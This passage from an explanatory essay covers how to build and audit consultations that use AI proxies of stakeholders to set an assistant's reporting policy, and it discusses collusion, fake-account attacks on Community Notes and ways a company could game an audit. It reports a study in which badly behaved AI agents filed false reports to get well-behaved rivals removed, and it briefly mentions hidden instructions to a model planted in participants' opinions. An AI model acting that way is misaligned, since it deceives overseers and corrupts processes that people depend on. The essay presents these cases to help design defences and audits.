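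A small payment for honesty won't deter someone with a large stake in the rule. Suppose option C would be worth $10 million to a firm that sells crime-detection software. The firm recruits 50 of the company's 1,000 participants, and their false answers raise the chance of C by five percentage points. That increase is worth $500,000 to the firm, or $10,000 per recruit, far more than a $25 reward for honesty. But the same reward exceeds what an ordinary participant would gain by lying. If the rule matters to her as much as $100 would, and her answer has one chance in a thousand of deciding it, lying gains her at most ten cents.

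Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, proved that no limited budget can fully solve this problem. They considered advisers who predict an event, such as a flood, and also care what the government does about it. If the government acts on the average prediction, then in the worst case the advisers' lies move its decision by at least about

(γ / β) × (ℓ² / *n*)

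Here γ is the limit on the advisers' combined stake, β is the budget for payments, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average, and *n* is the number of advisers. More advisers or a larger budget would help. If the stake comes from a bribe, a large enough budget can make bribery unprofitable. But Wüthrich and colleagues assume that the government eventually learns whether the flood happened. The company has nothing similar to check opinions against, so its position is probably worse.

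Collusion can even make the truth serum penalise honest people. Suppose 30% of 100 participants favour option A and everyone predicts this correctly, so nobody gains or loses. Now 40 of them, who hold the same mixture of views as the rest, agree to choose A whatever they think. With the 18 honest supporters among the other 60, they raise A's share to 58%. Those 60 still predict 30%, so even if the conspirators predict 58%, the average prediction is only 39%. Everyone who chose A scores log (0.58 / 0.39), or about 0.40, and the company would pay them for it, while honest opponents of A score about −0.31 and would be fined.

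*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) says that under any payment scheme, a coalition will give whatever answers earn it the most. Some schemes can resist coalitions that are small or poorly coordinated, but one operator with many fake accounts acts as a large, well-coordinated coalition. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the truth serum also gives people less reason to be honest when they already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. The company would therefore weaken the truth serum by publishing a poll beforehand. Truth payments are best suited to making ordinary participants more careful, in a group the company has chosen at random.

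### The negotiation: equal budgets

Each agent should get the same total word limit, say 500 words for the whole discussion, and divide it among its messages as it likes. A fixed limit per message would be harder on an agent that has to explain how a misunderstanding led to an arrest. If 500 words aren't enough, the panel can put the account of the arrest in the briefing that every agent reads.

With five agents and five rounds, rotating the speaking order lets each agent speak once in every position, but one still speaks last in the final round, just before the final draft. The company can avoid this by having all the agents submit their last messages at the same time.

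Every agent should run on the same model, with the same instructions about when to compromise. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that agents acting for a user often let other agents' influence override their own reasoning, and it treats apparent expertise and style of argument as possible causes. To also follow the advice to use several models, the company can repeat the whole discussion, with a different model for all the agents each time. Participants can't choose a tougher agent under this procedure, and some will resent that.

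Agents could also report one another for misrepresenting the people they speak for, but badly behaved agents can misuse reporting to get rivals removed. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed to market products, run chatbots or catch fish. Half the agents in each simulation behaved badly because of either their training or their prompts. When any report led to immediate removal, badly behaved agents filed false reports against their rivals. In two of the three settings, those whose bad behaviour came from training got well-behaved agents removed almost as fast as they were removed themselves.

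Ye and Steinhardt then weighted reports by each agent's reputation. Under their method RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of two thirds. When the agents who report an agent have a high enough combined reputation, another model checks its behaviour. An agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. After four of each, its reputation is still 6/11, or 0.55. A second version, EscRepVote, counts each false report more heavily than the one before. If the first counts for three points, the second for six and so on, the same agent's reputation falls to 6/37, or 0.16.

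The researchers tried five methods in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them and always did much better than chance at removing the right agents. Removing anyone who filed a rejected report was the best method in several cases but worse than chance in one. The simulations were simple, with every agent either good or bad, and the researchers did not test attacks on the model that checked the reports.

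The company could use this method to decide which complaints to investigate, but it should not use it to weight opinions. A checker can compare an agent's claim with an interview but cannot establish that option B is correct, so an agent's reputation would come to reflect how often it agrees with the majority. Reputations also take time to build, and most participants take part only once.

### The combination: writing apart from counting

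A model can draft the statements, but an ordinary program should count the votes under the registered rule. This division limits the damage from prompt injection, and generative social choice relies on a similar one. Participants should also be able to add their own drafts.

An explicit rule also lets anyone measure how open a vote was to manipulation. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compute the outcome of each test election for every ballot that one voter could have cast. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so each person has five alternative rankings. For a vote of 1,000 people, the company could try each alternative, changing one person's ranking at a time, in 5,000 quick recounts. It would learn how many participants could have gained by lying, but not what a group could have done together.

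The rule could also favour drafts that appeal to people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does. On X and several other platforms, users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate them. The system shows a note only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

where μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is, *f*ᵤ is the user's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness, and the note appears if this exceeds about 0.40. In effect, the algorithm arranges the raters by viewpoint and draws a straight line through their ratings. If only one side likes a note, the line slopes steeply, and the algorithm attributes that support to slant. If both sides like it, the line is high in the middle, and *i*ₙ is high.

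The system learns a user's viewpoint only from past ratings, so an attacker can fake one. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, simulated such an attack with real data from X. They had fake accounts rate old notes as people of various viewpoints would, then agree on a target note. Of the notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% would have passed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. None of the notes already classed as unhelpful could pass with so few. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone plans. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If the existing raters all come from one side and like the note, such a rating from the far end of that side makes the line steeper, which raises it in the middle.

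In response, X compares each note's score with a second score based only on ratings it requested from users, and blocks the note if the two differ too much. If the system samples 1% of users, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts, which raises the cost to roughly $3,000. That would deter a hobbyist, but the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on its net neutrality campaign. The $30 estimate leaves out X's other defences, such as looking for accounts that often vote together.

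Coordinated raters can also block notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. When about 20% of raters worked together, they could suppress every helpful note with a particular slant and leave the others untouched. In some polarised populations, about 5% could suppress nine in ten. Even with honest raters, the algorithm often failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. The raters were simulated, so these percentages may not apply to real users. Still, the company would be wise to use cross-group support only to shortlist drafts, and to ask a random sample to choose among them.

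### The announcement: letting people say no

Ratification means putting the final text to real people who can reject it. They should be a new random sample, because people who helped write the text may like it for that reason. A second sample costs about as much as the first, and a rejection could delay the process by months. But ratification protects against errors at every earlier step, including ones nobody has noticed.

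The company could still manipulate the vote by offering a bad alternative. If people have to choose between option B and an assistant that reports shoplifters, B will win easily. The panel should therefore write the ballot, and a rejection should lead to the registered fallback.

Whoever runs the procedure could also repeat the vote until a text passes. If 58% of the public accept a text and the threshold is 60%, a sample of 1,000 people will pass it about 10% of the time by luck. With three samples, the chance of at least one pass rises to 27%. The register should therefore allow only one vote on each text and require a real change to the text before another vote.

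### Safeguards that conflict

Anonymity makes some checks impossible. The air quality agency in Los Angeles discovered forged emails by contacting the supposed senders, which it could not have done if they had been anonymous. Credentials reduce this problem because the company can send questions to a pseudonymous mailbox. But someone who distrusts the police may also distrust the credential. The company could let that person speak to a panel member in confidence, and consider their reasons without counting their vote.

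Rules that are harder to manipulate also tend to respond less to what people want. In Wüthrich and colleagues' formula, halving the decision's response to the average cuts the limit on manipulation to a quarter, but it also halves the effect of an honest change of opinion. A median likewise doesn't reflect how strongly the wrongly arrested man objects. The company could set the number by the median and require the panel to answer serious objections in writing, whoever makes them.

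Openness helps both attackers and critics. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker could process all the notes for $20 or less, but they used the same data to find the weakness and help X reduce it. The company can safely publish some things in advance, such as the lottery, a median rule and the threshold for ratification, because knowing them doesn't give anyone a way to cheat. It should give the panel its methods for spotting fake responses before collecting responses, and publish those methods afterwards.

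### A light design and a heavy one

| Step | Light design | Heavy design |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Staff write it and register the design | Independent panel writes it and registers the design |
| Proxies | Three models, every result published | Every configuration on the panel's list; participants confirm their proxies |
| Input | 300 people from a survey firm | 1,000 people chosen by lottery, plus extra people from small affected groups |
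| Negotiation | None | Equal budgets, repeated with each model |
| Combination | Majority vote on fixed options | Open drafting, then a registered vote |
| Announcement | "We asked for advice" | Vote by 1,000 new people who can reject the text |

The light design is enough when a mistake does little harm, the company can easily reverse it, and the company claims only to have taken advice. It would suit deciding whether the assistant should suggest a crisis line or a lawyer first. The choice between options A, B and C needs the heavy design, because a wrong report can bring the police to the home of someone who has never used the assistant, and failing to make a needed report can lead to a death.

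The heavy design involves at least 2,000 real people, so it gives up most of the savings that made simulation attractive. The proxies can still find objections and improve the drafts before people spend time on them, but real people make the decision. If the company can't wait for this process because users are already describing plans to hurt someone, it could use the light design to choose a rule that expires after six months, and appoint the panel on the same day.

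## Auditing a reported agreement

Suppose the hypothetical company announces that 82% of 1,000 simulated stakeholders accept option B, under which its assistant reports a user only when a life is in danger. A regulator or journalist should first ask how many real people the company surveyed, since it could have built every proxy from demographic labels without surveying anyone.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2026) states that AI-generated responses are not participants and that researchers shouldn't call such data a "poll" or "survey". Some companies use these terms anyway. 50+1 (2026), which collects election polls, described two cases from a single week when it explained why it excludes AI-generated data from its collection.

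The company might add a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, which would be right for a random sample of 1,000 people. For proxies, the margin covers only the chance variation in which personas the company drew. Running 100,000 proxies would cut it to 0.24 points but would not bring the figure any closer to what people think.

### Records to ask for

An auditor needs:

- a log of every run, including discarded ones, with its date, settings and result
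- the full prompts, including any text the proxies read before the question
- the source of each persona, and whether a real person has checked it
- the history of the options, including any the company reworded or removed
- the raw answers from proxies and from any real participants
- the decision rule, and the date on which the company fixed it

AAPOR's checklist, *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), requires researchers to disclose the exact wording, any instructions to chatbots, the method of generating AI responses, and the number of human responses. It doesn't explicitly require them to disclose discarded runs, which matter a lot here because a simulation is cheap to repeat. A company can also edit its log of runs, so the auditor should compare the log with the model provider's bill. If one run takes 1,000 calls to a commercial model, and the company reported one run but paid for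 40,000 calls, it has to explain the other 39,000, which are enough for 39 more runs. A company that runs a model on its own computers won't have such a bill.

Raw opinions can identify people even without names, especially now that AI tools can piece together small details, so the auditor may have to read the opinions in confidence.

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for letting a simulation inform policy. One is accountability, which means the record should name whoever made each important choice. Otherwise the developer, the sponsor and the policymaker can all blame one another. American discrimination law, for example, requires a decision traceable to an identifiable actor. The sponsor shouldn't control the validation, and the people affected should have a formal way to contest the result. Another precondition is that those affected help design, check and interpret the simulation.

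The remaining precondition concerns marginalised groups. Luo and colleagues would have the company check its proxies for wrongly suspected people against what those people report about their own lives, because police records reflect the same policing that wronged them. If the company can't do this, it should exclude the group from its claim and say so prominently. They also warn that an imperfect figure can gain authority once it enters an official record, and may then become a baseline for later models.

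### A worked audit

All the numbers in this audit are invented. The auditor finds that the company could have defended using any of three models, four persona templates, two question wordings and two option orders, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations. She runs them all. Acceptance of option B ranges from 41% to 86%, with a median of 58%, and the company's 82% is the second-highest result. The company had said it would adopt the rule if at least 60% accepted it.

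| Model | Lowest acceptance | Median | Highest | Configurations reaching 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 48% | 55% | 0 of 16 |
| Second | 50% | 58% | 66% | 6 of 16 |
| Third | 60% | 70% | 86% | 16 of 16 |
| All | 41% | 58% | 86% | 22 of 48 |

The choice of model can determine whether the rule passes, since it always fails with the first model and always passes with the third. The four highest results all come from the third model with the same persona template. Reversing the options moves the result by only four points, and changing the wording by five.

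Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. *Increasing transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated it on two studies, which had reported that the link between women's religiosity and the stage of their menstrual cycle differed between single women and women in relationships. Steegen et al. listed other reasonable ways to process the same answers, such as counting different days as fertile or treating a woman who was dating one person as being in a relationship. Only 7 of 120 combinations gave a statistically significant result in the first study, and 88 of 210 did in the second. They recommend including every plausible option, even those that seem less plausible than others.

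The auditor can conclude that the 82% is fragile, but not that the company cheated. Someone who picked a configuration at random would get one of the top two only 4% of the time, but companies don't pick at random, and this one may have chosen the newest model and the most detailed personas for honest reasons. The log would help to show how many configurations the company ran. If it ran only one, it was probably unlucky or careless, but if it ran 30 and published this one, it misled its readers.

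Registering the configuration in advance would show that the company didn't choose it after seeing the results. It wouldn't make the 82% more robust, because, as Steegen et al. point out, an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when made in advance.

The auditor also shouldn't replace 82% with the median or the average (59%) of all 48 results. The average is the result the company could expect if it picked a configuration at random. It isn't an estimate of public opinion, because all three models may be wrong in the same direction.

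### Asking 200 people

The auditor therefore asks 200 randomly chosen people, and 108 of them, or 54%, accept option B. The 95% confidence interval is

0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200)

or about 47% to 61%. This rules out 82% for the population she sampled, unless many people refused to answer or misunderstood the question. It doesn't show that a majority accepts the rule, because the interval includes figures below 50%, and it doesn't show that a majority rejects it either. Support probably falls short of the company's 60% threshold, but the interval just includes it. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 1,060 people. She should also give each wording to half of them, since wording can sway people as well as proxies.

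Half of the 48 configurations fall inside the human interval, but they may not be reliable for the company's next rule. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match in one setting can't guarantee that a model is unbiased in another. It cites Cui, Li and Zhou's simulation of 156 experiments, which reproduced most of the main effects but, depending on the model, also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

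A safer approach is to use the human answers to correct the simulated ones. Suppose the auditor drew her 200 people at random from 1,000 real people whom the proxies represent. The proxies for those 200 accept option B 80% of the time, and the other 800 proxies accept it 82.5% of the time. The corrected estimate is

54 + λ(82.5 − 80)

where λ says how far to trust the proxies. With λ = 1 the estimate is 56.5%, and with λ = 0 it is just the human result. The proxies' general tendency to say yes cancels out, and they contribute only the difference between the people she asked and those she didn't. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies this formula to simulated surveys, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that correcting with even a small number of human answers can reduce bias. Hullman and colleagues caution that the gain in precision may be modest. The company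 would still need the 200 people, but it might not need 1,000.

### Questions with known answers

The auditor can also test the proxies on questions that real people have already answered. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a pilot of such a test. A model receives a description of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, along with the group's real answers to several questions. It then predicts what percentage of the group chose each answer to another question, and the evaluators compare its predictions with the real percentages. The real answers come from the organisation's Global Dialogues, which, according to its research director, Agnew, consult people from over 70 countries every two months.

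Comparing whole distributions reveals errors that a majority can hide. Suppose 50% of a group really accept a rule, 30% are unsure and 20% reject it, while the proxies give 70%, 20% and 10%. Acceptance exceeds rejection in both, but the shares differ by 20, 10 and 10 points. Half the sum of these differences is 20, so a fifth of the group is in the wrong category. The auditor should calculate this error separately for each group. If it is 5 points for users in general and 20 for people who have been arrested, the company shouldn't use proxies to represent people who have been arrested.

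The framework tests how well a model predicts a group's answers when given that group's earlier answers. The company's proxies may be given only a few labels, so the auditor has to test the exact configuration the company used. She should prefer unpublished questions, because the model's training data may include published results. She also has to decide what score is good enough. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that institutions have no shared standard for "representative enough".

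The standard of evidence should depend on the claim. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish between predicting individuals' answers, matching the spread of answers, and preserving relationships such as differences between age groups. They had four models simulate Europeans' attitudes to AI. Some of the simulated samples ranked age and education groups much as the real survey did but got the levels wrong, and views on concrete uses of AI at work were especially hard to reproduce. The company's 82% is a level and its rule is about a concrete use, so evidence that its proxies rank groups correctly would not support the claim.

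Accuracy figures can also mislead. Hullman and colleagues describe AI agents, built from long interviews with 1,000 people, that were "85% as accurate" on a survey as the people themselves. This figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers and the agents matched 68%, the reported accuracy would be 68 / 80 = 85%.

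### Disturbing the procedure

An auditor can test what the result depends on by changing the inputs and running the procedure again, for example after shuffling the opinions, swapping the option labels or removing one participant. Removing one participant from a plain count of 1,000 changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it can matter far more when a model combines the opinions. Suppose a model reads 200 opinions and chooses option B in 70 of 100 runs. Removing a single opinion usually leaves that figure between about 60 and 80, the range expected from chance, but removing one woman's opinion cuts it to 31. The auditor should then read her opinion, which may contain a hidden instruction to the model or a good argument that nobody else made.

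Removing one person at a time won't expose 50 fake accounts that all make the same point, because the other 49 remain. The auditor should also remove whole clusters of similar opinions. Finally, she can replace every opinion with one that opposes option B. If the model still chooses B, people's opinions had little effect on the result.

An auditor can test whether the procedure rewards lying by running a copy of it with a participant who exaggerates their opinion. Exaggeration helps a participant when the result is an average but not when it is a median, so the test is most useful when a model writes the result and the effect isn't known in advance. The auditor should also run a version that rewords the opinion without exaggerating it, because any change of wording may affect the output. If exaggeration shifts the output much more than rewording does, the procedure rewards lying, but this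 doesn't show that anyone lied.

Proxies may also accept almost anything. Suppose 82% accept option B, and 74% of the same proxies accept a rule that the assistant must never report anyone, even when a life is in danger. At least 82 + 74 − 100 = 56% accepted both. The auditor should put the same two rules to real people. If people accept both about as often as the proxies did, "accept" is too weak a word, and she should ask which rule they prefer. If people accept both less often, the proxies are too agreeable. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour) proposes quality checks that a team can use before it pays for an expensive survey.

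She can also repeat Anthis and colleagues' comparison by asking proxies to judge another group's statement. If 78% accept it, only four points of the 82% depend on which group's discussion produced the statement.

The auditor also has to find out whether the text forbids anything. She can imagine the company adopting each option and claiming to have followed the text. If all three fit, 82% support for the text is no evidence for B. Option B itself would clearly forbid reporting a shoplifter. She should then have people on both sides, not just their proxies, apply the text to sample conversations. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers not to rely only on language models to evaluate work that language models have done.

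### How to game an audit

A company that knows an audit is coming can influence which configurations count as defensible. In the worked example, it could call the first model outdated and drop that model's 16 configurations, which would raise the median from 58% to 63.5%, above the threshold. Or it could keep all three models and add two close variants of the third that give the same answers. The audit would then look more thorough, with 80 configurations, and the median would be 64.5%.

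Critics can also manipulate the choice of configurations. An opponent of option B could add an obsolete model that rejects every rule, and enough bad configurations can make any result look fragile. Steegen et al. accept that deciding what is reasonable is subjective, and they set no threshold for calling a result robust.

Several precautions make this harder. People on both sides can agree on the list before anyone runs it, and give a reason for each exclusion that would still hold if the model had leaned the other way. Every configuration can be required to do reasonably well on questions with known answers before it counts. The auditor can also report each model separately, as in the table, so that near-copies don't outweigh the others.

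Once the company knows that 54% of people in the human check accepted option B, it can also adjust the personas until 54% of the proxies do too, and then announce that real people have validated its simulation. The match would be weak evidence that the proxies can predict people's answers to the next question. Cummins found that a configuration chosen because it fitted one half of a small human sample could fit the other half badly.

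A tuned average can also be wrong about the people who matter most. Suppose 20 of the 200 people had once been wrongly suspected, and only 5 of them accepted option B, compared with 103 of the other 180. The tuned proxies might show 54% acceptance in both groups, which would match the total exactly but be 29 points too high for the wrongly suspected group. With only 20 people, the true figure for that group could be from about 9% to 49%, so the auditor would need to recruit more of them before estimating it.

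The best protection is to keep some human answers secret. *Beyond the Mean* adjusts its simulators using 74 respondents and tests the simulators on 1,392 others. An auditor could likewise give the company a small sample for tuning, then score its final configuration once, on different people and on questions the company hasn't seen. If the company could try again after each failure, it would gradually learn the hidden answers.

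These checks fail if the company can hire several auditors and publish only the most favorable report. An independent panel should therefore choose the auditor, and the company should agree before the audit starts that the panel will publish the findings whatever they are.
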